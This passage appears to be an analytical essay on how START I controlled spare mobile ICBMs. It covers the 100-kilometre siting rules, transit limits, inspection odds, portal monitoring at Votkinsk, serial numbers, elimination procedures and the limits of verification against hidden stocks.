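Article IV also required stores of nuclear weapons for heavy bombers to be at least 100 kilometres from certain air bases. This rule was much harder to enforce because the parties did not list the stores in the database and made no specific provision for checking compliance. An analyst who found bomber weapons in a bunker would have had no declared location to compare it with. According to the Federation of American Scientists copy of the commentary, the rule had "little practical effect" and the Soviet side had insisted on it for symmetry.

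### The 100-kilometre rule

Paragraph 11 requires factories, repair plants, storage sites, loading facilities and destruction sites for a type of ICBM to be at least 100 kilometres from places that hold launchers for that type. The launcher sites include silo and rail-mobile bases, deployment areas where road-mobile launchers routinely move, test ranges where the missile is flown, plants and storage sites for the mobile launchers, and training facilities that keep real launchers.

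The distance usually applies only between missiles and launchers of the same type. A store of SS-25s may stand beside a silo base for SS-18s, because an SS-18 silo cannot fire an SS-25. Article V requires that no launcher be able to fire a second type of missile without conversion, but the treaty gives no technical standard for meeting this requirement and no procedure for verifying it. If a government had secretly built launchers that could fire two types, it could have reloaded them from nearby stores that complied with paragraph 11.

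The parties were stricter about new facilities. Any new site that may hold spare missiles for silos, or the equipment that lowers missiles into them, must be at least 100 kilometres from every silo base, whatever missile types are involved. Test ranges and space launch sites must also be at least that far from every silo base, rail-mobile base and deployment area. According to the commentary, the limits on spare missiles at bases would be "severely undercut" without this rule, since a crew could fetch reloads from a nearby test range.

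Paragraph 11 also requires 100 kilometres between training facilities and test ranges. Otherwise soldiers could tow the 40 launchers allowed for training to a neighbouring range and arm nearly all of them with the 35 missiles allowed for tests.

### How much delay 100 kilometres buys

According to the commentary, most of these distances are meant to hinder rapid reload, but it does not estimate how long 100 kilometres would take. A convoy averaging more than 25 kilometres per hour could finish the drive in under four hours, the threshold for mobile launchers.

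The table shows driving times at several assumed speeds. The second column uses the minimum legal distance in a straight line, and the third uses a road 30 percent longer. In the last column, the launcher and the missile start at opposite ends of that longer road and meet halfway, which requires a transporter-loader to carry the missile and load it onto the launcher.

| Average speed | 100 km, straight line | 130 km by road | 130 km, meeting halfway |
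|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 5 h | 6 h 30 min | 3 h 15 min |
| 30 km/h | 3 h 20 min | 4 h 20 min | 2 h 10 min |
| 40 km/h | 2 h 30 min | 3 h 15 min | 1 h 38 min |
| 60 km/h | 1 h 40 min | 2 h 10 min | 1 h 5 min |

Loading adds to these times. If transferring a missile takes two hours, a launcher that drives 130 kilometres to a depot at 40 kilometres per hour is ready after five and a quarter hours, which is too slow to count as rapid reload under the treaty. If a transporter-loader meets it halfway at the same speed, the launcher is ready in a little over three and a half hours. The distance therefore delays a reload by a few hours at most on good roads, and is most effective when combined with the limit on transporter-loaders.

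For road-mobile missiles the real distance may be much longer, because paragraph 11 measures from the edge of the deployment area. A deployment area may cover 125,000 square kilometres. A circular area of that size has a radius of about 200 kilometres, so a launcher at the centre is about 300 kilometres from the nearest permitted depot, a ten-hour drive at 30 kilometres per hour. A commander who planned to reload could avoid most of this delay by keeping launchers near the edge.

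The first two reloads for each type of missile would be closer still, because the distance rule does not apply to the two spares of each type at a mobile base.

Distance is even less of an obstacle to reloading silos. The threshold is 12 hours, and if loading took no time, a truck could cover 100 kilometres in that period at little more than walking pace. *Does "New START" Fumble Reloads and Rail-Mobile ICBMs?*, a New Paradigms Forum commentary critical of the later New START treaty, describes the SS-25 as apparently capable of reloading and says Soviet strategists had planned to decontaminate and reload silos over a few days. A drive of a few hours would add little to that time, and the limits on spare missiles and loading equipment at silo bases matter more.

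A distance rule also makes preparations easier to see. A crew fetching a missile from a distant depot must move a large vehicle along a public road or railway, whereas a crew taking one from the next building can work under a roof. In peacetime, this movement could warn the other side of a breakout. During a nuclear war, it could go unnoticed because the satellites might no longer be working and nobody might be watching.

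### Missiles in transit

Governments have to move spares, for instance from a factory to a depot, so paragraph 9 permits spares to be in transit. The treaty defines transit as a one-way movement between permitted places, and paragraph 12 limits each transit to 30 days. Without a time limit, a government could have kept a missile on a train indefinitely and claimed that it was in transit.

The 30-day limit is generous, since a train that averages 20 kilometres per hour for 12 hours a day covers 7,200 kilometres in that time, enough to cross most of the Soviet Union. This leaves room for bad weather and poor track, but an analyst who sees a missile away from any listed site may have to wait weeks before its position alone proves a breach.

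Article IV does not limit how many spares may be in transit at once or set a minimum stay between journeys. A government could send a missile from one depot to another, unload it briefly and send it back under a new 30-day allowance. The 100-kilometre rule applies to facilities, so a missile in transit may pass close to launchers of its own type. Missiles in transit still count toward the limit of 250, so a government that complies with the treaty has little to gain from moving them constantly. A government that cheats could gain more, because a missile on a train is away from the sites that inspectors visit.

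Under a narrower exception, rail-mobile test launchers may leave a test range for trials on the railway. They must return to the same range within 30 days without visiting another facility. Only one train with at most three launchers may be out at a time. Each side may make six launcher movements a year, so two trips by a full train use up the annual limit.

### Why the number of sites mattered

A short calculation shows how the ceiling of 50 storage and repair facilities, in paragraph 8, protects a fixed quota of inspections. Suppose inspectors can make five visits a year to such facilities, choose at random, and never visit the same one twice in a year. The probability that they reach a particular site is the number of visits divided by the number of sites:

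- With 10 sites, it is 5/10, or 50 percent.
- With 50 sites, it is 5/50, or 10 percent.
- With 500 sites, it is 5/500, or 1 percent.

If hidden missiles stay at the same site for three years and inspectors choose sites afresh each year, the chance that they visit that site at least once rises to about 88 percent with 10 sites, 27 percent with 50 and 3 percent with 500. A government could make inspection almost worthless by declaring 500 depots, without breaking any rule about missiles.

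Five visits is an illustrative figure. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the treaty allowed 15 inspections a year to check updated data, with no more than two at any one facility. Those inspections also had to cover other places, such as submarine bases. Even if all 15 went to storage and repair sites, each of 500 sites would have only a 3 percent chance of being inspected that year.

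The ceiling of 50 storage sites was still loose. Neither side had more than ten in 1990, so each could have multiplied its sites by at least five and cut the yearly chance that a given site would be inspected from 50 percent to 10 without violating the treaty. New sites would have cost money and attracted attention, which may explain why the negotiators accepted such a high limit. A limit of 15 or 20 would have done more to keep inspections effective.

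Large-scale cheating is easier to find than these figures suggest. If a government with 50 sites hides extra missiles at ten of them, five random visits have about a 69 percent chance of reaching at least one of the ten. Inspectors could also use satellite photographs to choose suspicious sites. Because spare missiles are allowed at these sites, finding some there does not prove a breach. To detect a surplus, inspectors must count the missiles and compare the total with the owner's declaration.

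### Rocket motors

Inspectors at depots would learn little if a government could assemble missiles in a secret plant. Paragraph 10 addressed this danger by restricting solid-fuel motors for the first stages of mobile missiles. It did not cover liquid-fuel motors, but neither side had a liquid-fuel mobile ICBM.

Such a motor may be kept only at plants that make and store motors, at test sites, or at factories that assemble the mobile missiles. Once workers attach the nozzle, through which the exhaust leaves, the motor may be kept only at the missile factory or a test site, and no longer at a plant that only makes and stores motors. The commentary treats a motor with its nozzle as closer to a finished missile. This is a sensible point to tighten control because, for missiles kept in stages, a first stage already counts as a missile.

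Inspectors had no right to make routine visits to the listed motor sites, although foreign monitors watched the factories that assembled mobile missiles. Inspectors enforced the motor rule by searching for motors elsewhere. A single first-stage motor at a repair plant or depot where the treaty did not permit it was a violation, even if its owner had no other missile parts there.

The parties did not limit the number of motors. A government could have accumulated hundreds at a listed plant, and the location rule would not have helped anyone prove that it had more than it needed. To turn them into missiles, it would have had to use either the monitored factory or an undeclared one, where even one motor would have been illegal.

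### The exceptions and what they cost

The existing Soviet stores at Khrizolitovyy and Surovatikha were closer than the required distance to areas where missiles of the same type were deployed, but the Fourteenth Agreed Statement allowed them to remain. They still had to be at least 20 kilometres from any deployment area and 60 kilometres from the maintenance facilities and restricted areas of road-mobile bases. A restricted area is a small zone containing the garages for a group of road-mobile launchers.

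At 30 kilometres per hour, a truck covers 20 kilometres in 40 minutes and 60 kilometres in two hours, while the normal distance takes three hours and 20 minutes. With two hours of loading, a launcher that started near the edge of its area could be ready in under three hours. Article IV also sets no limit on missiles at an individual store, so either site could lawfully have held far more than the two spares of each type allowed at a base. For launchers near these stores, the exception removed much of the protection against reloading. The Soviet Union could not extend the exception to other sites, because it could not reopen either store after eliminating it. Surovatikha remained in use, and by 1998 the United States understood that it was the only place where Russia destroyed SS-17s and SS-18s.

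The parties also exempted the Plesetsk training facility from the distance rule, subject to the facility's cap of 12 real launchers. If all 12 were for SS-25s, pairing them with missiles from the range would have added 12 warheads, or 0.2 percent of the 6,000 allowed. The exemption conceded little until Russia announced in 1999 that it would include the training area within the test range. Russia argued that launchers with training models could be at any declared facility. The United States read the treaty as allowing them only at training facilities, but said that as a matter of policy it would not object to up to 20 such launchers at the range. The United States withdrew that statement a year later, according to the U.S. State Department.

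The INF Treaty had emptied the storage buildings for intermediate-range missiles. START I let their owner convert them to store ICBMs, even if they were closer to a silo base or test range than the 100 kilometres required of new facilities, provided that the stored missiles were not of a type assigned to that base or range. This saved the cost of new buildings and added little risk that stored missiles would be used to reload launchers, as long as the launchers nearby could not fire the stored type.

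Space launch facilities were a more serious gap, since inspectors could not enter them at all. Both sides used old ICBMs and SLBMs to put satellites into orbit and wanted to protect that work. The treaty as signed allowed each side five such facilities with 20 launchers in total, and no more than ten of these could be silos or mobile launchers. Since a site could hold no more missiles than launchers, each side could keep only 20 missiles at these facilities, apart from retired silo and submarine types, but inspectors could not confirm that number.

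A government could also exempt part of a closed ICBM base from later inspections by redesignating that part as a space launch facility. To prevent abuse, the parties required the government first to remove all strategic weapons and support equipment, destroy the launchers outside the retained area, and accept a closing inspection.

The treaty limited spare missiles to certain kinds of site, but a party could declare new sites of those kinds. At Nenoksa, Russia separated part of a submarine-missile test range and declared it a space launch facility. In March 2000 the United States accepted the new boundary on the understanding that its inspectors could enter the separated area once, during their next inspection of the range. The same month, the United States said it would consult the other parties at least 120 days before declaring a space launch site outside its own territory, but noted that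 the treaty did not require their agreement.

### Did location replace counting?

START I set many rules about where spares could be kept, but it controlled only some types of items by location instead of number.

| Item | Closed list of places | Overall ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Spare missiles for mobile launchers | Yes | 250 |
| Spare mobile launchers | Yes | 110 |
| Retired single-warhead mobile missiles | Yes | None |
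| Spare missiles for silos | Yes | None |
| Spare SLBMs | Yes | None |
| First-stage motors for mobile missiles | Yes | None |
| Retired or former silo and submarine missiles | No | None |

For silo missiles and SLBMs, the treaty limited where spares could be kept but not their total number. This distinction mattered in a dispute over the Minuteman I, an old American silo missile. Its first stage had the same dimensions as that of the Minuteman III, which was still in service, and Russia maintained that a Minuteman I was a Minuteman III. In 1996, when the United States had 26 Minuteman I first stages, its delegation replied that the disagreement had "no practical consequences" because the treaty did not limit the number of either missile in storage. It was right about the numbers, but the location rules applied to the Minuteman III and exempted the Minuteman I, so on the Russian reading all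 26 would have had to be at permitted places.

The treaty used both methods for mobile missiles in service because knowing where missiles are kept does not establish how many there are. Suppose Russia had kept 400 SS-25s in its declared depots, with every depot at the required distance and every journey under 30 days. A satellite could have photographed each site daily without finding a missile in the wrong place, yet Russia would have been 150 missiles over the limit. A list of permitted sites also does not reveal whether an unlisted one exists, and finding no missiles in the places inspectors have searched is little evidence that none are hidden elsewhere.

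A correction to the treaty's database changed the declared number of Soviet spare missiles for mobile launchers from 60 to 66, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Both figures were far below the limit of 250, and all the missiles could have been at permitted places in either case. Checking where they were kept therefore could not show which figure was right, and someone had to count them.

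## Checking the numbers and the places

A government that wants to know how many spare missiles another government has can proceed like an auditor in a warehouse. The auditor counts the stock once, records what comes in and goes out, and later checks whether the shelves hold what the books predict. START I contains no formula for this, but its monitors, notices and inspections supplied every term of the following one, which applies to spare missiles for mobile launchers:

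closing stock = opening stock + missiles leaving the factory + missiles taken off launchers for storage − missiles installed on launchers − test launches − eliminations

### One year of accounts

The table follows a hypothetical country through one year.

| Entry | Missiles | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 200 | Declared data and the first round of inspections |
| Left the factory | +30 | Foreign monitors at the gate |
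| Taken off launchers for storage | +12 | Notices and launcher counts |
| Installed on launchers | −25 | Notices and launcher counts |
| Launched in tests | −5 | Tracking of the flight and exchange of flight data |
| Eliminated | −10 | Inspectors who watch the destruction |
| Closing stock | 202 | Six-monthly data and later inspections |

The country ends the year with 202 spares, 48 below the ceiling of 250. A second calculation guards against errors in the launcher entries. Loading a spare onto a launcher doesn't change the country's total of spare and deployed missiles. Only production, tests and eliminations do, and they raised the total by 30 − 5 − 10 = 15. Of the 25 missiles that crews installed, 12 replaced ones they had removed and 13 went onto new launchers. Deployed missiles therefore rose by 13 and spares by 2, which matches the total increase of 15. If the country misreports a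 loading, only the split between spare and deployed missiles is wrong, and the other side can correct it by counting launchers.

Suppose instead that the country declared 200 spares at the start but had 260. Its true closing stock is 262, which is 12 over the limit, while the books show 202. Every addition and removal recorded that year is accurate, and the sum balances. The hidden 60 carry over into every later year, because the same additions and removals apply to both totals. Even perfect monitoring of a factory cannot reveal missiles that left before the monitors arrived, so someone has to find the missiles themselves.

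### The opening count

The U.S. State Department's *Protocol on Notifications* required each side to give the serial number and location of every existing ICBM for mobile launchers, along with the updated data due after the treaty entered into force. This list made it much harder to hide surplus missiles at declared sites. An inspector who counts 14 missiles in one depot learns little about whether a declared national total of 200 is correct. But if the declaration lists each missile's serial number and location, the inspector can immediately spot an extra missile, a missing one or an unlisted number at that depot.

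Inspectors then checked the data through baseline inspections, which the U.S. State Department's *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* allowed from 85 to 205 days after entry into force, or roughly from March to June 1995. Each side could have ten teams at work at once on baseline inspections and visits to new sites, so a government with surplus missiles could not count on moving them between depots ahead of a single team. At a base for road-mobile missiles, the inspected side had 18 hours from the start of the inspection to bring its launchers back, and the team could inspect the maintenance facility and every restricted area.

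Baseline inspections covered bases, depots, repair plants, loading and training facilities, test ranges and destruction sites, but not missile factories or any place missing from the database. They would not have found 60 extra missiles kept in an unlisted warehouse.

For the SS-25, the earlier INF Treaty narrowed this gap. American inspectors had been at the gates of the assembly plant at Votkinsk, about 1,000 kilometres east of Moscow, since the treaty took effect in 1988. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Soviet Union had told American negotiators that it would keep building SS-25s there, which looked like the banned SS-20. An SS-25 that American inspectors had never seen would therefore most likely have left the plant before mid-1988, or come from a plant they did not know about.

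### At the factory gate

START I allowed each side to keep permanent monitors at the plants that assembled the other's mobile missiles, an arrangement known as portal monitoring. Every new missile has to leave its assembly plant, and watching the plant's exits is easier than watching a whole country. The United States could monitor Votkinsk and the Ukrainian plant at Pavlograd, which assembled the SS-24. The Soviet Union, and later Russia, could monitor the Thiokol plant at Promontory, Utah, which did the final assembly of the Peacekeeper.

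According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Linton Brooks, who negotiated START I for the United States, later said that the United States monitored Votkinsk because its officials worried that the other side might hold many spare missiles and many spare launchers and combine them. He added that the worry had not proved genuine, but he was speaking with hindsight, after monitors had spent years counting the missiles that left Votkinsk.

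Much of the monitoring depended on the layout of the plant. The owner had to fence it and send everything large enough to be or contain a mobile missile through one gate, the portal, which could have at most one railway line. The plant could also have two other road exits, where monitors could measure vehicles and send large ones to the portal, and up to four staff doors, each no more than a metre wide. No open tunnel could pass under the monitored strip around the plant, and no canal could cross it. Except in an emergency, the owner had to tell the monitors before an aircraft landed inside the fence. When railcars had to leave the plant to turn around, two monitors went with them and watched them until they came back.

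At least 30 minutes before a large object reached the portal, an escort had to declare whether it was or contained a missile. The checks that followed depended on the answer, according to the U.S. State Department's *Procedures for Continuous Monitoring*:

- If the escort declared a canister full, monitors read its serial number, looked at the outside and measured it at points that the escort chose. They could not open it.
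- If the escort declared a canister empty, the owner had to prove it by removing an end cap, taking out the contents or letting monitors make an image of the inside with equipment that would not damage it.
- If the escort declared that a large vehicle held no missile, the owner could have the monitors measure it, weigh it or look inside. If one method left the question open, they moved on to another.

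Monitors could look into canisters declared empty but not those declared full. A government that wants to exceed the limit has to get missiles out without declaring them, so the risk is that it hides them in objects it declares as something else, such as empty canisters. Declaring an empty canister full only adds a missile to the government's own declared total. Even if it later filled that canister with a missile from a secret factory, it would have no more missiles than it had declared.

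The size threshold was a more serious weakness. For a Soviet missile of an existing type, monitors used a cylinder with 90 percent of the diameter and length of the shortest form of an SS-25 canister that holds a missile without its front section. A first stage alone is much shorter than this cylinder, so a lorry carrying one could leave through a side exit after a quick measurement. The treaty partly addressed this at plants that built mobile missiles with several warheads, where monitors could check up to five times a year that no first-stage motor was leaving with its nozzle attached. They had no such right at a plant that built only single-warhead missiles such as the SS-25.

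A team could have up to 30 monitors. It could add up to 15 more, for a combined total of 90 days, while it surveyed the site and installed its equipment. The U.S. State Department's *Characteristics and Methods of Use of Equipment* lists television cameras at the portal among that equipment. The monitors lived near the plant, could inspect the perimeter at any hour, and could use direct telephone lines to their embassy. The U.S. Defense Department's Defense Threat Reduction Agency staffed the post at Votkinsk with its own people and contractors.

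Monitoring could begin 30 days after entry into force and had to end within a year of notice that production had stopped. If a plant had stopped production before 31 May 1994, monitors could stay only until 31 May 1995, less than five months after monitoring could first begin. Russia's right to set up a post at Promontory lapsed on 27 April 2001, a year after the United States gave notice that it had stopped producing the Peacekeeper. The Americans stayed at Votkinsk until the treaty was about to expire. RIA Novosti's *Russia opposes monitoring of missile plants under new deal with U.S* (2009) reported that they left on 4 December 2009, after more than two decades under the two treaties.

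### Serial numbers and notices

Monitors at a gate can count missiles but cannot follow them across a country, so the parties tracked each missile by a permanent identifying number and notices of its movements.

The U.S. State Department's *Procedures Relating to Unique Identifiers* defines a unique identifier as a non-repeating alphanumeric production number that the owner applies with its own technology. A Soviet missile that existed at treaty signing had the number only on its canister. A missile built later had one number on its canister and another on its first stage. The owner had to declare which two numbers went together and could not change either one. This pairing made it riskier to put a different missile into a known canister, although inspectors could read the inner number only if it was visible without opening the canister or if the owner took the missile out for destruction.

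Inspectors could read the numbers on spare and deployed mobile missiles, except those in silos. This exception covered all deployed Peacekeepers, since none was on a mobile launcher. Missile types not associated with mobile launchers, such as the Minuteman II and Minuteman III, had no such numbers. The first stages of these two missiles look alike, so the United States put permanent decals with Roman numerals on them to help inspectors count each type, according to the U.S. State Department.

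These serial numbers were ordinary factory markings and were not tamper-proof, so a government could cheat by painting the same number on two canisters and keeping them at different depots. To detect this, inspectors would have to read both numbers at times too close together for one missile to have been moved between the depots. Ten simultaneous baseline inspections could do that. In later years only one routine inspection could take place at a time, but a team could go straight from one site to another, and the inspected country had to get it there within 18 hours of learning the destination. Finding the same number at two depots 2,000 kilometres apart on consecutive days would have been strong evidence of duplication.

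The notices connected one sighting of a missile to the next. Their main deadlines were as follows:

- Each side updated the whole database every six months.
- It reported any other change in the data within five days, with the serial number if a mobile missile was involved.
- It reported the transit of a spare missile within 48 hours of its completion, giving the two facilities, the dates of departure and arrival, the means of transport and the serial number.
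- It announced a new facility at least 30 days before the first missile or other treaty item appeared there.
- If it retired a mobile missile type, it reported the number and location of the remaining missiles every three months.

The transit notice came only after the missile had arrived. Since a journey could last 30 days, an analyst who photographed a canister on a train just after it left might wait 32 days for the notice explaining it. The rule for deployed mobile launchers was stricter. The owner had to give at least 24 hours' notice before moving one to another base. If the launcher was road-mobile, the owner also had to report its route after the journey, giving at least one location for every four days it spent outside its deployment area.

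The U.S. State Department's *Annex 1 to Notification Protocol* lists the serial-number notices among the information the parties did not release to the public, so outsiders could not follow these movements.

### Inspecting declared sites

The treaty provided for 12 kinds of on-site inspection, several of them for bombers or for the number of warheads on a missile. After the baseline period, the main check on spares was the data-update inspection, in which a team compared a site with its latest declaration. Each side could conduct up to 15 of these a year, at most two at one site.

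The value of these inspections depended on surprise. The inspecting side gave at least 16 hours' notice of its arrival but waited 4 to 24 hours after landing to name the site. Within an hour of the naming, the host had to stop missiles, and any container or closed vehicle large enough to hold one, from leaving the site. It had to bring the inspectors there within nine hours of the naming. For a road-mobile base, it had 24 hours and also had to recall launchers from the surrounding area.

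The owner thus knew at least 20 hours ahead that inspectors were coming, but had at most an hour to empty the site they chose. It could narrow down the possible sites from the airport the inspectors used, because each point of entry served a particular set of facilities. Until the team arrived, the owner's staff enforced the ban on movement, and satellites were the only outside check on them. The owner might have been able to move one canister out within the first hour, but moving twenty would have required a convoy that was already waiting.

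On arrival, the escort gave the team the number of missiles at the site and a diagram showing their locations. Up to ten inspectors had 24 hours to inspect the site, which could be extended by eight hours if the escort agreed. They could patrol the boundary, stand at the exits and look into any building or container large enough to hold the smallest item they were looking for. At declared sites, this was a missile's first stage, which is smaller than the near-complete missile that monitors looked for at a factory gate. The U.S. State Department's *Procedures for the Inspection of Covered Objects* directs inspectors to confirm the declared numbers and check that the site holds no other such items.

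Inspectors could do this only within the boundary on the agreed diagram. If a depot had two separate parts with a road between them, a canister on the road was off limits until it entered one of the parts. Inspectors could not take their own photographs, but they could ask the escort to photograph something suspicious with an instant camera, and each side kept one print. At a road-mobile base, a data-update team could look at the maintenance facility, where the spares were, and only one restricted area of its choice.

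Other inspections covered changes in the list of sites. Each side could inspect the other's new facilities within 60 days of being notified of them. When the owner closed a site, inspectors could confirm the closure within 60 days. The site then no longer appeared in the owner's regular data but had suitable buildings and perhaps a railway line, so it would have been a convenient place to hide missiles. Each side could therefore make three visits a year to formerly declared facilities, with no more than two to any one of them.

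The inspecting side could carry out "suspect-site inspections" only at listed plants, not wherever it had suspicions. The database named six at the start. A plant joined the list if it had no permanent monitors and began building missiles at least as large as a mobile ICBM, or if monitoring there had ended and the owner had not turned it into another kind of inspected facility. The parties could also take a site off the list, as they did with Bershet', according to the U.S. Department of Defense. Each suspect-site inspection counted toward the yearly limit of 15 data-update inspections, so a government that made four had 11 left for all the other side's bases, depots and repair plants.

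This restriction was practical because the plants on the list could have built or hidden a mobile missile, and a short list protected other industrial and military sites from foreign visitors. But the United States would have had no right to send a team to a warehouse outside the database, even if American analysts had suspected it.

### Satellites and open displays

Satellites could observe any site, listed or not, but could not see through roofs. According to the summary reproduced in the Heritage Foundation's *New START*, seven times a year either side could choose bases and ask the other to display its road-mobile launchers, rail-mobile launchers and heavy bombers there in the open. Satellites could then count launchers normally kept in garages.

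A display helped check the accounts by confirming the number of deployed launchers, and therefore how many of a country's missiles should be on launchers and how many should be spares. It needed no foreign team on the ground, but it gave no direct evidence about the spares, which stayed in storage.

After an exercise in which launchers dispersed from their bases, the other side could also inspect up to 40 percent of the bases involved, or one base if that was more. The inspectors checked that the launchers and missiles at the base, together with those still away, did not exceed the declared number. Without this check, a government could have brought extra missiles into its bases as launchers returned from an exercise.

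### Destroying surplus missiles

An owner that reported destroying a missile but secretly kept it would gain an uncounted weapon. The procedures for eliminating mobile missiles were therefore stricter than those for other missiles. To remove a spare silo or submarine missile from the count, the owner only had to make it unusable and report that it had done so. For mobile missiles, the parties agreed on a list of steps and on inspectors to watch them, according to *START I -- Article by Article Legal Analysis*.

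The owner gave 30 days' notice and brought the missile to a declared destruction site. It had to remove the warheads beforehand, but it could choose when and where, and it could keep them. Inspectors then measured the missile and canister and read the serial numbers. If they still could not identify the type of missile in the canister, the owner had to help, for instance by opening a maintenance hatch, cutting a hole or, as a last resort, taking the missile out. Soviet negotiators had resisted being required to take missiles out of their canisters, partly because they said the solid fuel was unstable and dangerous outside the canister's controlled environment.

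The owner then burned the stages or blew them up, unless it had first removed all the solid fuel by liquefying it. It crushed, flattened, cut in half or blew up the nozzles, the motor casings, the sections between the stages and the front section, including the platform that had held the warheads. It had to divide a one-piece canister into two or three pieces, or crush, flatten or blow it up. After watching, the team leader confirmed in a report only that the inspection was complete. The governments studied the report and then judged whether the owner had complied.

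To eliminate a road-mobile launcher, its owner had to destroy the mechanism that raised the missile for firing and the supports that steadied the vehicle. The owner also had to cut at least 0.78 metres off the chassis and could not reattach the pieces. According to the same analysis, the parties added that ban because Soviet workers had welded sections back onto some SS-23 launchers after destroying them under the INF Treaty. The owner could use the shortened vehicle for other work, which the Soviet Union wanted for economic reasons, but had to cut the railcar of a rail-mobile launcher in half.

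Owners could also use up surplus missiles in flight tests. Each test left an empty canister that looked like a full one from the outside. The parties dealt with used canisters in a separate exchange of letters. The owner had to report when it moved them, and inspectors could look inside any canister declared empty at a test range, missile base or destruction site. The owner could refurbish a used canister or destroy it, and inspectors had no right to watch the destruction.

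### One SS-25 from factory to destruction

Suppose workers at Votkinsk finish an SS-25 after the treaty takes effect. They put one serial number on its first stage and another on its canister. Before the missile leaves, the escort gives both numbers to the American monitors. The monitors read the canister's number, measure the canister and record one exit. Russia reports the new missile within five days, and it counts toward the limit of 250.

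A train takes the missile to a depot. Within 48 hours of its arrival, Russia reports the journey and the serial number, so the United States can match the canister at the depot to the one its monitors saw. The missile appears in the next six-monthly data as one of the depot's spares. An American team making a data-update inspection there can read the number again. The notices should show where every missile went, so a missing canister would indicate a discrepancy just as an extra one would.

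Some time later a second train takes the missile to a base for road-mobile launchers, and Russia sends another transit notice. In the maintenance facility, the missile is one of the two spare SS-25s that the base may hold. A crew then replaces an old missile on a launcher with the new one, and Russia reports the change within five days. The new missile is now deployed, and the old one is a spare. Inspectors can still read the new missile's number at the base, and satellites can count its launcher during an open display.

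When the missile is replaced after years of service, it becomes nondeployed again. It then travels to a destruction site, which requires another transit notice. Russia announces the destruction at least 30 days ahead. American inspectors read the number on the canister and compare it with the record from Votkinsk. If the crew takes the missile out, the inspectors can also read the number on the first stage, perhaps for the first time, and check that the pair matches. They watch as workers burn the stages and cut up the canister. Russia reports the change within five days, and the total falls by one.

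A government that wanted to keep this SS-25 unrecorded would have had to get it out of the factory unseen, before the first step. It could have removed the missile from the depot later and hidden it, but it would then have needed a false notice of transit to a site where inspectors might look for the number, or a duplicate canister to put in the missile's place.

### Finding a missile at an undeclared place

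The inspections worked best at declared sites. The table shows how much each check could help detect a spare missile hidden elsewhere.

| Check | Could it find the missile there? |
|---|---|
| Baseline and data-update inspections | No, but they could find that a declared missile was missing |
| Monitors at the factory | No, but they could catch it on its way out |
| Serial numbers | No, because nobody could go there to read them |
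| Notices | No, since the owner wrote them |
| Suspect-site inspections | Only at a listed plant |
| Inspections of formerly declared facilities | Only at a site that the owner had once declared |
| Open displays | No, they covered launchers and bombers at bases |
| Satellites and other intelligence | Yes, if the missile was visible or someone revealed it |

The location rules mattered even at sites where the United States could not demand entry. A photograph of an SS-25 at an unlisted warehouse was evidence of a breach, and the United States could demand an explanation for it.

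The factory monitors, the serial numbers and the limits on where missiles could be kept each created a different obstacle to building up a secret stock. A government that used a monitored factory had to smuggle the missile out in pieces and assemble it elsewhere. A secret factory avoided the monitors, but its missiles had no numbers on the list. Moving one into a depot or base was risky because an inspector might read its canister, so the government also needed secret storage, and perhaps secret launchers and crews. Each extra place, journey and witness increased the chance that satellites or spies would detect the stock.

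Monitors at the Votkinsk factory could not tell whether a missile they had counted last year was still in a declared depot, but an inspector with a list of numbers could. Inspectors saw only a sample of depots each year, but they had less to miss if few uncounted missiles were leaving the factory. Arms Control Wonk's *Votkinsk Portal Monitoring Facility* (2009) argues that watching production provides some confidence against a breakout with missiles designed to be hard to find.

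These checks could not verify the opening stock. If the Soviet Union had built 60 SS-25s before monitors came to Votkinsk, stored them in an unlisted place and never moved them, no monitor would have seen them leave the plant and no inspector would have had a reason to visit. The stock would have lost value over time, because solid-fuel missiles age and sending them to a repair plant or test range would have exposed them to inspection, but it could have remained usable for years. This is probably part of why the Senate Intelligence Committee put nondeployed mobile ICBMs first among the items that the United States could not monitor with high confidence.

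## Compliance disputes and New START's decision to drop the cap

American officials knew before START I took effect that they could not rule out a hidden stock of Soviet missiles. Robert Gates, then Director of Central Intelligence, testified in 1992 that his agencies would have difficulty counting nondeployed mobile missiles, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The New START Treaty* (2010). The Soviet Union could have built missiles before monitoring began and stored them at undeclared sites.

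Under START I, each side promised not to use "concealment measures" against the other's satellites, but the promise did not apply to "cover or concealment practices" at missile bases and in deployment areas, or to shelters that protect weapons from the weather. The Senate Intelligence Committee pointed out that the treaty defined neither term and warned that disputes could follow. For example, the treaty left unclear whether a net over a missile in a deployment area was lawful cover or unlawful concealment.

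### How much a hidden stock would matter

From the Reagan years onward, American administrations answered such doubts with a standard called effective verification. Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to President Reagan, told senators considering the INF Treaty that the United States had to detect a militarily significant breach "in time to respond effectively and thereby deny the other side the benefit", but did not have to detect every breach.

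By this standard, a small hidden stock of SS-25s was tolerable. Sixty of them would have carried 60 warheads, or 1 percent of the 6,000 that START I allowed. To add them to a first salvo, Russia would also have needed 60 extra launchers with trained crews, and satellites could have photographed their exercises. A hidden stock of 125 SS-24s would have been more serious, because it would have carried 1,250 warheads, about 21 percent of the limit. But Russia never deployed more than 36 rail launchers, so it could have put at most 36 of these missiles, with 360 warheads, on trains at one time.

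Effective verification protects better against breakout than against reloading. A government preparing a breakout has to build launchers and train crews in peacetime, which gives the other side a chance to notice and respond. Hidden missiles meant only for reloading can stay in a warehouse until a war begins, so there may be nothing to detect in time.

Experience under the INF Treaty and START I reduced concern about hidden missiles but did not end it. As inspectors visited Russian bases and learned how production worked, some earlier American estimates of Soviet weapons production proved too high. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee treated this as a success for verification, and it probably was. But if analysts expect 500 missiles and a country declares 400, the declaration alone cannot show whether the estimate was wrong or 100 missiles are hidden.

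### The SS-23 missiles in Eastern Europe

The worry about earlier stocks proved realistic in 1990, when the United States learned that the Soviet Union had transferred SS-23s, a shorter-range missile banned by the INF Treaty, to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria. According to the U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation and Disarmament Agreements* (2005), the transfer did not violate the treaty because it took place before the signing in December 1987. The three countries were not parties to the treaty, so they had no duty to declare or destroy the missiles.

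The INF Treaty had been in force since June 1988. The Soviet Union had declared its missiles, and American monitors were at the Votkinsk factory, but neither measure could reveal missiles that had already left the country. The communist governments of all three countries had fallen in late 1989, which may have contributed more to the discovery than satellites did.

Destroying the missiles took much longer than finding them. Germany and the Czech Republic destroyed theirs during the 1990s. Slovakia, which had inherited some when Czechoslovakia split, finished in October 2000 with American financial help. Bulgaria began in July 2002, and American observers confirmed in January 2004 that it had finished.

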